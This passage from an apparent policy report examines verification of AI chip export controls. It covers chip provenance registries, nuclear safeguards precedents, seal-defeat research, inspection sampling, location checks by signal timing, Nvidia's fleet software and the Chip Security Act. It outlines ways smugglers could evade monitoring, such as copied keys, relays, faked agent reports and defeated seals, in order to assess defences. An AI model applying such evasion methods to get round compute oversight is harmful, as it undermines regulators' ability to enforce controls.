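A registry can hold a chip's history as well as keys. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) describes a proposal by Prabhu Jayanna of AMD to record where a device came from, how it was built and whether anyone has altered it since. If each company signs its part of the record, a buyer can check whether the chip's history is consistent. The signatures don't prove that the records are true, because a foundry that planted a Trojan could still sign a normal manufacturing record.

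Once a key has leaked, a valid signature no longer shows which chip produced it. The registry's operators might notice if the same identity appeared in Texas and Singapore at once, but a careful smuggler would let only one of the chips answer. Revoking the key makes both chips fail the check, and the owner of the genuine one then needs an inspection and a new key. A physically unclonable function doesn't solve this if the attacker obtains the key the chip derives from it, because another device can then use the key without copying the silicon.

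A leak of keys from the manufacturer would be far worse than a leak from a single chip. Nvidia says it destroys its copies of each H100's private key, so a thief should not find a list of them. But someone who stole the key that certifies new chips could create any number of fake chip identities with valid certificates. Checking chip identities against a separate registry would expose the fake ones, unless the thief could also add entries to the registry. In that case, inspectors would have to rely on physical checks and records made before the theft.

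### China's questions about the H20

Doubts like these led to a dispute in July 2025 over Nvidia's H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company on 31 July to explain the chip's alleged security risks and submit supporting material, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

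The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "mature", according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*. Neither statement shows that the H20 contains such functions. Proposals to add tracking are poor evidence that the chip already has it, though they give buyers a reason to ask.

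In August 2025, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that the company's GPUs have backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and said they should not have them. It compared a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also rejected comparisons with "find my phone", because that is optional software the user controls.

Nvidia's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government read them using keys held in reserve. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia argues that any built-in control likewise gives attackers a single point to attack.

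This argument has some force against on-chip licensing, which depends on the licence authority and its signing keys. It is weaker against a mechanism that only reports a chip's identity or location, which could expose information about the owner but would not give anyone a way to stop the chip.

Nvidia's denial also does not establish what future firmware will do, so even a buyer who had somehow checked every transistor would need to examine each update before installing it. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive told the US Senate Banking Committee that the company had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Such a tool need not be able to disable anything, but a suspicious buyer would want to see how it works.

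### Telling a safety lock from a kill switch

A circuit that stops a chip when its licence expires can be used to enforce a treaty or to cut off a rival's computers during a trade dispute. Petrie calls the proposed security blocks "off-switches". The use depends on who can issue licences and under what rules, which inspectors cannot learn by examining the chip under a microscope.

Inspection can still answer part of the buyer's question. If the public key is built into the wiring, a laboratory could read it from a sample and confirm that it is the agreed key. The laboratory could also look for a second key or a path around the check. But it could not learn who holds the matching private key or whether someone has copied it. Failing to find a second key would also be much weaker evidence than finding one, because the chip has billions of transistors to search.

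A buyer would have more reason to accept a lock if its own government helped design it, held one of the signing keys and could take apart chips of its choice. The arrangement could also limit when the other signers may refuse a licence. The drawback for the other side is that a rival gets a close look at the lock and perhaps a veto over licences.

A state that remains unconvinced can refuse to buy the chips and use domestic ones instead. Those may have no safety mechanism, or one that only the domestic manufacturer understands. In the second case, the other side faces the same problem of checking what is inside.

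## The record of seals and inspections in nuclear safeguards

A chip that passes its factory checks then spends years in its owner's building, where a regulator can only visit it. CNAS and Ansari both favour tamper evidence for this period, and Ansari bases the approach on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. These checks, known as safeguards, have combined seals with visits since the 1960s, which makes them the longest available test of the idea. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

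### Declarations, seals, cameras and visits

A state first declares its nuclear material and facilities. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities and must send accounting reports and design information for them, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors measure the material and compare their measurements with the declared amounts.

Measurements alone can miss a diversion of nuclear material. Suppose a plant records 1,000 kilograms of plutonium arriving and 600 leaving, but inspectors find 392 kilograms instead of 400. If the measurements are accurate to about 1%, the missing 8 kilograms could easily be measurement error, yet the IAEA treats that amount as roughly enough for a bomb. ESARDA (2008), the European association for safeguards research, notes that the probability of detecting a diversion falls as the amount of material at a plant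 grows, which makes seals and cameras more important.

An inspector who has weighed and sealed a container can come back years later and accept the recorded weight if the seal is intact. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. The agency checked over 17,000 non-electronic seals in 2021, according to Wagman's article *Small device, big effect* in the agency's magazine. Some of them protected the agency's own cameras.

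Cameras cover places where containers can't stay closed because people have to use the material inside. According to the IAEA, they take still pictures at intervals ranging from one second to ten minutes or more. An enrichment plant needs frequent pictures, while a storage site needs fewer because moving anything there takes a crane and a good deal of time. American Nuclear Society figures from around 2020 list 1,563 cameras and 137 facilities that the IAEA monitored remotely.

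Inspectors still have to visit sites to measure material and check the seals and cameras. The IAEA carries out ad hoc inspections, which typically check a state's first report or a transfer abroad, and routine inspections, which may be scheduled, at short notice or unannounced. It can also request a special inspection when the others leave questions open. Inspectors announce most visits in advance, and Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a slide presentation, calls the inspections hardly "surprising". It quotes the standard agreement, which requires at least 24 hours' notice for some routine inspections and a week for others. The state may send people to accompany the inspectors, as long as this doesn't delay the inspectors' work.

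### How Johnston's team defeated 244 seals

Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and later at Argonne, that specialised in defeating seals. Defeating a seal means opening and reclosing it, or replacing it with a copy, without the inspector noticing.

Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, reported defeating all 94 seal designs they tried, from adhesive tape to electronic devices, with tools that one person could easily carry. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, gave results for 393 attacks on 244 designs. The table shows the fastest attack on each design.

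| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a practised attacker | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of attacking one more seal of the same design | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

More expensive seals were hardly better. The most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar made an attack take only 0.3 seconds longer on average.

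Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, argue that defeating a seal mostly means fooling people. A seal holds evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives but sounds no alarm, so the attacker has time to repair the damage or fit a counterfeit. The counterfeit only has to match the features the inspector checks, so an inspector who reads only the serial number will accept a different seal with the right number. Johnston thinks inspectors need to learn the likely attacks on the particular seal they are checking, handle examples of attacked seals and practise.

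General expertise may not be enough to detect tampering. At a 2006 conference on seals, 71 tamper-detection specialists examined packaging that a college student had tampered with using simple methods. Statistically, they did no better than random guessing.

Johnston's team proved only 7% of its attacks, or about 28, in blind tests on the people who used or inspected the seals. Inspectors missed another 7% in less formal tests. For just over half, users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work, and for the remaining 34% the team relied on its own judgement. The reported attack times also leave out the practice an attacker needs and the difficulty of reaching the seal unobserved. Even so, the blind tests alone are a good reason not to trust a seal until someone skilled has tried to defeat it.

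Johnston and Warner say 19% of the 244 designs, or about 46, had a role in nuclear safeguards, though not necessarily as IAEA seals. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, warn against confusing the two kinds of safeguards when judging their effectiveness. In domestic safeguards a state protects its own material from thieves and dishonest employees, while in international safeguards the state itself is the suspect. A chip owner trying to circumvent an on-chip mechanism is in the same position as the state under international safeguards, with private access to the seal for months at a time.

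### Better seals and better checks

Johnston found simple, cheap countermeasures to 60% of the attacks and harder but feasible ones to another 27%. Most of the simple countermeasures involved installing and inspecting seals differently, with little change to the seals themselves.

His team also proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds a secret showing that nobody has opened it and erases the secret when someone does. An ordinary seal has to create and keep a sign of tampering, which an attacker can remove. An attacker would have to recreate the erased secret to hide that an anti-evidence seal had been opened. An enclosure that erases a chip's attestation key works on the same principle. Johnston and Warner expect some of the same difficulties as with enclosures, such as battery life and false alarms, and complain that nobody is interested in better seals.

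The IAEA has since changed its most common seal. The old one, which dates from the 1960s, is a copper and brass capsule that closes a loop of wire. An inspector had to cut the wire and take the capsule to Vienna, where staff compared the markings inside it with a record. Heidi Smartt of Sandia National Laboratories told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that this work took about two staff and that looking for signs of tampering was "relatively subjective". The new seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and has a unique pattern etched into it. The inspector photographs it at installation and again at each visit, and software helps compare the pictures on the spot.

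Other seals reveal tampering in different ways. The COBRA seal is a loop of optical fibres. Closing it cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shone through the loop forms a pattern that is hard to copy. An electronic version sends light pulses through its loop and records the time of every opening, according to the IAEA. Sandia has developed a prototype that turns brown wherever damage lets in oxygen. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the material for the old metal seal costs about $1, a COBRA seal about $100 and an electronic seal up to a few thousand dollars.

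Comparing photographs makes inspections rely less on an inspector's eye, which was the weakness Johnston exploited most. It also gives attackers a reason to target the camera and its software, and his team had already listed tampering with the reader as a method. Johnston's published results are older than the new IAEA seal, so they don't show how long that seal would take to defeat.

### Iraq and the sites nobody inspected

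Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a weapon in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites it had not declared. Inspectors had no routine right to enter any of these places.

Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War exposed the programme. The UN Security Council authorised inspectors to go anywhere in Iraq, and a defector described the enrichment equipment. In June 1991 inspectors caught up with a truck convoy leaving a military site near Fallujah and photographed the equipment on board while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme the following month.

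Even perfect seals would not have helped, because the forbidden work took place where there were none. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In its June 2026 report, the agency said that without the protocol it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material.

An AI agreement would have the same problem with undeclared data centres. Ansari suggests that infrared images could reveal them by their heat, but notes that no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use.

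### North Korea and the age of its plutonium

North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces at the plant for traces.

One form of plutonium slowly decays into the element americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago its plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several separations over about three years. The plutonium and the waste also had different compositions, although they should have come from the same batch.

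In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production and let the IAEA monitor the freeze with seals and cameras. In December 2002 it removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

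The seals worked in 2002, because other governments knew at once that the freeze was over. But this did not stop North Korea, which had become an overt attacker. Inspectors returned in 2007 but had to leave again in 2009. In its annual report for 2022, the IAEA listed North Korea as a state where it carried out no safeguards and could draw no conclusion. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists being ready to return as one of the agency's priorities.

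### Iran and the lost count of centrifuges

Iran's case is closer to that of AI chips because it involves thousands of movable machines. These are centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Under a 2015 agreement, the IAEA monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts as well as the enrichment plants. Iran began to abandon its commitments in 2019, after the United States had withdrawn from the agreement, and in February 2021 it ended the extra inspections it had accepted under the deal.

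In June 2022 Iran removed the monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency permanently lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran had made. Inspectors could still count the roughly 20,000 centrifuges installed in declared plants. But if a workshop can make 100 centrifuges a month and the cameras are off for a year, the country could have anywhere from 0 to 1,200 extra centrifuges, and inspectors could not determine the number by visiting the workshop later. A gap in a chip factory's records would create the same uncertainty about how many chips it had made.

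The IAEA closely monitored the uranium itself until Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The agency estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to weapons grade, and its inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms. The United States joined the attacks nine days later. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

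Attempts to restart inspections have mostly failed. Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement over in November. The US and Israel attacked again in February 2026. After the US and Iran signed a memorandum in June, the head of the IAEA said inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But on 19 November, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter, and that the highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for.

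The IAEA has never inspected one enrichment plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. It still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran stored enriched uranium, but they can't show what the vehicles were carrying.

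According to Press TV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026), a report from Iranian state television, the country's nuclear chief has ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack as long as the IAEA declines to condemn the strikes. Whatever the merits of this position, it shows that a state can end inspections for reasons other than hiding a violation. Once inspections end, rivals cannot tell whether the state is cheating, and even a compliant state cannot easily prove its compliance.

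None of these three cases depended on someone secretly defeating a seal. Seals may deter states from trying, or a state may have defeated one without anyone noticing, and the public record isn't enough to tell which.

### How many chips to sample

Inspectors at a data centre could not examine every chip, so they would check a random sample of *n* chips. If the owner has altered a share *f* of the chips, and a check spots an altered chip with probability *d*, then each check finds a violation with probability *fd*. When the stock is large, the chance that all *n* checks find nothing is (1 − *fd*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ.

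| Share altered | Chance that a check spots an altered chip | Chips sampled | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 300 | 78% |
| 1% | 5% | 300 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 3,000 | 95% |

The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Three hundred checks work about as well on a million chips as on 100,000. The owner can lower the chance of detection by altering a smaller share of the chips. In a cluster of 100,000, 0.1% is 100 chips, which is too few to train a leading model but might be enough to pass data secretly between clusters.

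A low chance of detection can still deter some owners. In the earlier example of a secret training run, cheating was not worthwhile if the chance of detection was above 20%. Inspecting a sample of 300 chips would deter that company even if it altered only one chip in a thousand, provided the checks were reliable.

The 78% in the table assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently of the others. Johnston's results suggest that errors are often shared, because an inspector who doesn't know about an attack will miss it every time. If there is an even chance that the inspectors know the owner's method, and they always spot it when they know it, the chance of catching the owner is half of 95%, or about 48%. A larger sample could never raise it above 50%. Spending on training inspectors or varying the tests may therefore help more than spending on extra checks.

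Inspectors also cannot sample chips that are missing from their list, just as they could not select the undeclared buildings in Iraq for inspection.

### Announced and unannounced visits

An owner who knows the inspection dates can schedule forbidden work between them. If inspectors come every 90 days and a forbidden job takes 30, the owner can start the day after a visit and restore everything long before the next one. If the tampering leaves no trace, the chance of discovery is zero.

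If the inspectors instead choose the days at random, with a 1 in 90 chance of a visit on any day, they make the same number of visits on average. The chance of at least one visit during the 30 days is then 1 − (89/90)³⁰, or about 28%. For a job lasting 90 days, it is about 63%. The inspectors may still miss the altered chips during a visit, but the owner can no longer count on a period without inspections.

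Advance notice removes some of this benefit, and how much depends on the attack. With 24 hours' notice, an owner could easily reload approved firmware or reverse a driver change like the one that unlocked Nvidia's mining card, but probably couldn't repair a hole in a good enclosure or replace thousands of chips. Short-notice visits are therefore suited to detecting physical tampering, while detecting software changes requires either a surprise visit or a record that the owner cannot erase.

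Surprise visits are harder to arrange. Inspectors must live nearby or have visas ready, and guards can hold them at the gate while someone restarts the machines. An agreement would need to treat a delay of more than a few minutes as a violation in itself. Even a weak seal can help inspectors gain access. Johnston (2006) observes in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* that in treaty monitoring, the need to check a seal can be a reason to get observers inside.

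### Where chips differ from uranium

In some ways chips are easier to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can count them exactly, whereas every measurement of plutonium has a margin of error. Unlike a drum of uranium, each chip can also hold its own key and respond to remote checks between visits. The cost need not be prohibitive either. The IAEA put the cost of its extra monitoring in Iran under the 2015 agreement and the Additional Protocol at €10.4 million a year. A similar sum would be well under 1% of the price of 100,000 chips at $30,000 each.

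The number of chips is a larger obstacle. The IAEA uses about 18,000 seals a year worldwide, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Sealing each chip in a single large cluster would take more than five times as many, though sealing the racks instead would take only about 1,400 seals.

Nuclear seals work best on containers that can stay closed for years, but data centre racks have to be opened constantly for repairs. At the 5% annual failure rate assumed earlier, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 14 failures a day. Unless the racks contain spares, inspectors would have to live on site or let the owner's technicians break seals and report it. Chips are also easy to carry away and resell, a problem that US officials already face when they check exported chips abroad.

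A more basic difference is that inspectors can still find and weigh enriched uranium after the enrichment is over. The agency considered its checks on Iran's highly enriched uranium overdue after two and a half months. The product of a forbidden training run is a file, which the owner can copy to another country in hours. Computing also leaves nothing like americium to show when it took place. Inspectors who later found a broken seal could not get the model back. They therefore have to visit at intervals shorter than the shortest job that matters, or the chips have to keep reliable records between visits.

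Data centres also hold secrets of a kind that inspectors don't need to see when they weigh uranium. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI chips for sensitive work, and consider the conflict between openness and security the central political challenge for some agreements. A state might accept a seal on a rack but refuse to let a foreign inspector examine what the rack is computing.

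Expiring licences could limit the use of AI chips after inspections end. North Korea's reactor and Iran's remaining centrifuges did not need the IAEA's permission to run, but a licensed chip would stop once its allowance ran out, perhaps within weeks of the inspectors' departure. With the inspectors gone, however, the owner would have no reason to hide any damage and could openly attack the licensing mechanism. The restriction would then hold only as long as the hardware withstood the attack.

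## Locating and inspecting exported AI chips

Officials who want to check on exported AI chips have weaker rights and fewer staff than nuclear inspectors, who can enter a declared site because the state has signed a treaty allowing it. Most current proposals would therefore have the chips report their own locations, and officials would visit only in suspicious cases.

### US end-use checks

The United States inspects some of the goods it has exported under licence. Officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, may visit a foreign buyer before a sale to see whether it is a real business with a plausible use for the goods. They may also visit afterwards to see whether the goods arrived and stayed there. BIS calls both kinds of visit end-use checks.

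BIS does this with few people. In the mid-2020s it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. With help from embassy staff and visiting agents, they made more than 1,000 checks a year, which covered machine tools, aircraft parts and other controlled goods as well as chips. By comparison, the IAEA makes more than 3,000 checks a year for nuclear material alone.

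A 2004 Government Accountability Office audit found that the Commerce Department had completed post-sale visits for 428 of the 7,680 export licences it approved for countries of concern between 2000 and 2002, or about 6%. The visiting officials often did not check whether the buyer was complying with the licence conditions, and often lacked the technical training to do so. China also limited their access. The audit is old, but an officer visiting a data centre today would need even more specialised knowledge.

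BIS has no treaty right to enter a foreign building, so it relies on the threat of lost trade. Under a policy from October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS puts the company on a list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days, BIS can add the company to the Entity List, which cuts it off from most controlled US goods. The threat gives a company that wants more American chips a reason to cooperate, but has little effect on one that already has all the chips it needs.

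Once inside, an officer can count the servers, read the serial numbers and compare them with shipping records. The officer can also have each chip sign a random number, which exposes a false label unless someone has extracted the signing key. These checks show only where the chips were on the day of the visit. A rack of servers fits in a lorry, so a buyer could pass the inspection and ship the chips the following week.

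A visit can also miss a shortage. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from Nvidia. If so, an officer walking through those buildings would still have seen genuine chips at work. To find the shortage, someone would have had to count all the chips and compare the total with import records.

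### What a 10-millisecond reply proves

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that GPS is unreliable for locating chips between visits, because its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and an owner can fake them. Timing a signed reply from the chip avoids both problems. Proponents call the trusted servers that do the timing "landmarks".

Suppose a landmark server receives the signed reply after 10 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the signal travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. If the chip is known to need at least 2 milliseconds to produce a signature, that leaves at most 8 milliseconds for travel, and the limit falls to about 800 kilometres.

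The earlier limit of 1,500 kilometres for the same delay assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Radio links come close to that speed, and a well-funded smuggler could build a chain of them, so a regulator worried about smuggling by states should use this larger figure. For ordinary internet traffic, 1,000 kilometres is more realistic. Most chips will be much closer than the limit because cables take detours and equipment along the way adds delay.

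How useful this is depends on geography. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so even a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum would need about 13 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip that answers a Singapore server in 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. But Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi would need a reply within about a millisecond, not counting the time the chip takes to sign, to show that a chip there has not crossed the border.

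The method also reveals less than GPS would. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the method does not disclose a chip's exact position or the data the chip is processing. This may make foreign buyers more willing to accept it.

### Added delay, copied keys and relays

An owner can delay a chip's reply, but this cannot make the chip look nearer. Suppose a chip 400 kilometres from a server could answer in 5 milliseconds, which would place it within 500 kilometres. If the owner adds another 5 milliseconds, the reply only places the chip within 1,000 kilometres, which is less useful but still true. The same applies with several servers, because delays only enlarge the circle around each server, and the chip remains inside all of them.

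The regulator loses this protection if it treats a delay as an estimate of the actual distance. An owner could then add 3 milliseconds to the delay for one server and 8 for another, making the chip appear to be in a different city. A sound system uses each delay only to rule out places that are too far from that server.

To make a chip seem nearer than it is, the owner needs another device that can respond in its place, such as the second chip with a copied key described earlier. Location checks should use the GPU's own key, because the laboratory attacks extracted attestation keys from server CPUs but not from Nvidia's GPUs.

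Placing a relay (a computer that passes messages on) near the landmark server doesn't make a distant chip seem closer if the relay has to forward the random number to the chip and wait for the signature, because the signal still makes the whole journey. But a relay can fool a badly designed check that times one message and looks for the chip's signature in another. The relay can answer the timed message itself, and the distant chip can supply the signature later. To prevent this, the timed answer has to depend on both the random number and the chip's secret.

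An owner who has neither a key nor a relay can disconnect the chip. The server then receives no reply, just as it would if the chip had broken. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 million exported chips sit in 500 data centres and 5% fail each year. About 50,000 chips would stop replying because they had broken, and a smuggler could report stolen chips as broken too. Officials could require owners to keep every broken chip, then count those chips once a year, but visiting all 500 sites would take up as much as half of the roughly 1,000 checks BIS makes on goods of every kind.

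### What CSET found

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the most thorough public comparison of these methods. It judged them on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found signal timing and physical inspection the most feasible. Both did better than other ways of locating chips, and better than inventory software, video inspections and mail-in inspections, in which an owner sends chips to the inspector. Signal timing costs less than physical inspection and scales better, but following up on a suspicious result still requires a visit.

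The study describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". This sounds less optimistic than IAPS's estimate of under $1 million, but that estimate covered only software. CSET's preferred system also includes inspections, which means paying for officers and their travel. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* mentions demonstrations of the timing method on Nvidia H100s, which provide some practical evidence for the software part. However, a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show how the system would perform against a smuggler.

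CSET concludes that location checks would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, but warns that they have significant shortcomings that people in the debate have largely overlooked. A smuggler who has to disconnect a chip, invent a breakdown or extract a key faces extra cost and risk, but may still get the chip.

Much of the study's advice concerns who should run the system. CSET recommends that a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, know each chip's intended location and check it through every resale. Chips often change hands, and a seller may not know or want to report where a buyer has taken them. CSET also recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmark servers, because a company that profits from selling chips has a conflict of interest. Anyone who could alter a server's recorded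 location or clock could make a smuggled chip pass the location check without tampering with the chip itself.

CSET would let companies choose their own method at first while regulators compared the results. BIS could later make the best one mandatory.

### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia already offers a tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, that does part of the job of locating and inspecting exported chips. In 2025, Nvidia described it as an optional way for data centres to monitor the power use, temperature and errors of their GPUs. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it.

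The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send readings to an online service that Nvidia runs. The agent can read data but cannot change the machine's settings, and Nvidia publishes its source code so customers can see what it collects. Once a day, or on request, the service checks each GPU's firmware by attestation. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, these signed checks work on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, even though the H100 can produce signed reports for confidential computing.

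It is less clear how well the tool can establish a chip's location. Nvidia's introduction describes grouping machines into zones by physical or cloud location, but an owner could presumably enrol a machine in the wrong zone. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool also uses communication delays. These would be much harder to fake if the GPU signed the timed reply.

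The agent runs on a computer that the owner controls, so the owner could remove it, block its connection, or alter it to send made-up temperatures and addresses. The GPU's signature is the only part of the report that the owner could not easily forge. The tool therefore provides good evidence about a cloud company that wants to show it is obeying the rules, but much weaker evidence about one that wants to hide something.

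Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about as many as one of the largest training clusters uses, and only a small part of the chips Nvidia has sold. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must now join the monitoring programme to become official partners. This requirement should increase the number of GPUs covered, since losing partner status would matter to a company planning to buy more chips.

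If the tool finds a GPU in China, Nvidia cannot use it to switch the GPU off, but Tom's Hardware suggests the company could probably use the data to work out how the chip got there. Nvidia also says it will keep visiting customers after delivery to check that its products have not moved.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would turn some of these voluntary measures into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that would make the Commerce Secretary require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported or change hands abroad (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether a chip has reached a forbidden destination.

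The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination as an example. It also permits location checks by signal and statements from the companies themselves. Commerce decides which methods to use, and one is enough, so neither inspections nor changes to the chip are required.

Several deadlines became longer between the bill's introduction in May 2025 and the committee's vote:

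| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Make exporters report failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Require the stronger mechanisms judged appropriate | Commerce must | Commerce may, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026 on the March terms, exported chips would need a basic mechanism by December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030, if at all, and by then many of the AI chips now on sale would be too old for the most advanced work.

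The reporting rule is the part most relevant to circumvention. It would require a report to BIS if a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place and the problem was not fixed within a reasonable time. It would also require a report if there was evidence that someone had tried to disable or spoof the mechanism. The rule would therefore treat a missing confirmation as suspicious, but smugglers are unlikely to report one.

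The Act would not require chips to refuse forbidden work. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The quoted words limit only what the Act can require. They do not stop a manufacturer from adding such a mechanism voluntarily, although the group describes the clause as an explicit ban. Before the bill appeared, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster was planning legislation that would also prevent unlicensed chips from starting. A licensing scheme like Petrie's would need a separate law.

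### Periodic visits

Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections don't have to be random. A company that knew the date could bring chips back for the inspection or remove chips it was not supposed to have. The earlier example of inspections every 90 days showed how much random timing helps. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the problem is clear from the quoted text.

The word does not rule out surprise visits either, so Commerce could require them in its rules. But foreign governments may want notice before American officials arrive, so the visits would depend on their cooperation. Signal timing helps because a server can ping a chip at any hour without officials entering the country. If a company had sent its chips abroad and planned to bring them back for the inspection, it would have to explain why they stopped responding in between.

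Commerce may also keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but the March version does not require it to. Rehman wants this to be mandatory, which makes sense because inspectors need such a list to notice that chips are missing.

### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new", "untested" and "potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster, a physicist who used to design chips, told MIT Technology Review in November that the reaction of Nvidia's staff in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". He also said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

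One participant's memory of private conversations is limited evidence, but Nvidia's public conduct supports the account. In December 2025 the company confirmed to Reuters that its fleet software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether that could prevent smuggling. Less than a year later it presented the same software as a way to combat smuggling. Nvidia requires customers to use the software, which makes it hard for the company to argue that basic tracking is infeasible.

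The association has a better case on "untested", because nobody has publicly shown that location checks work across hundreds of thousands of chips in many countries when owners are trying to defeat them. The committee's text partly accounts for this by letting Commerce require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. That protects companies from impossible demands, but it also limits the first set of rules to techniques that exist at the time.

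By early December 2026, the Act's best route into law was the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed adding a group of chip bills to it. A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. These requirements presumably come from the Chip Security Act, though negotiators may have changed its terms since March. The House could vote within days, but the tracking rules were not yet law.

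### What a location does not reveal

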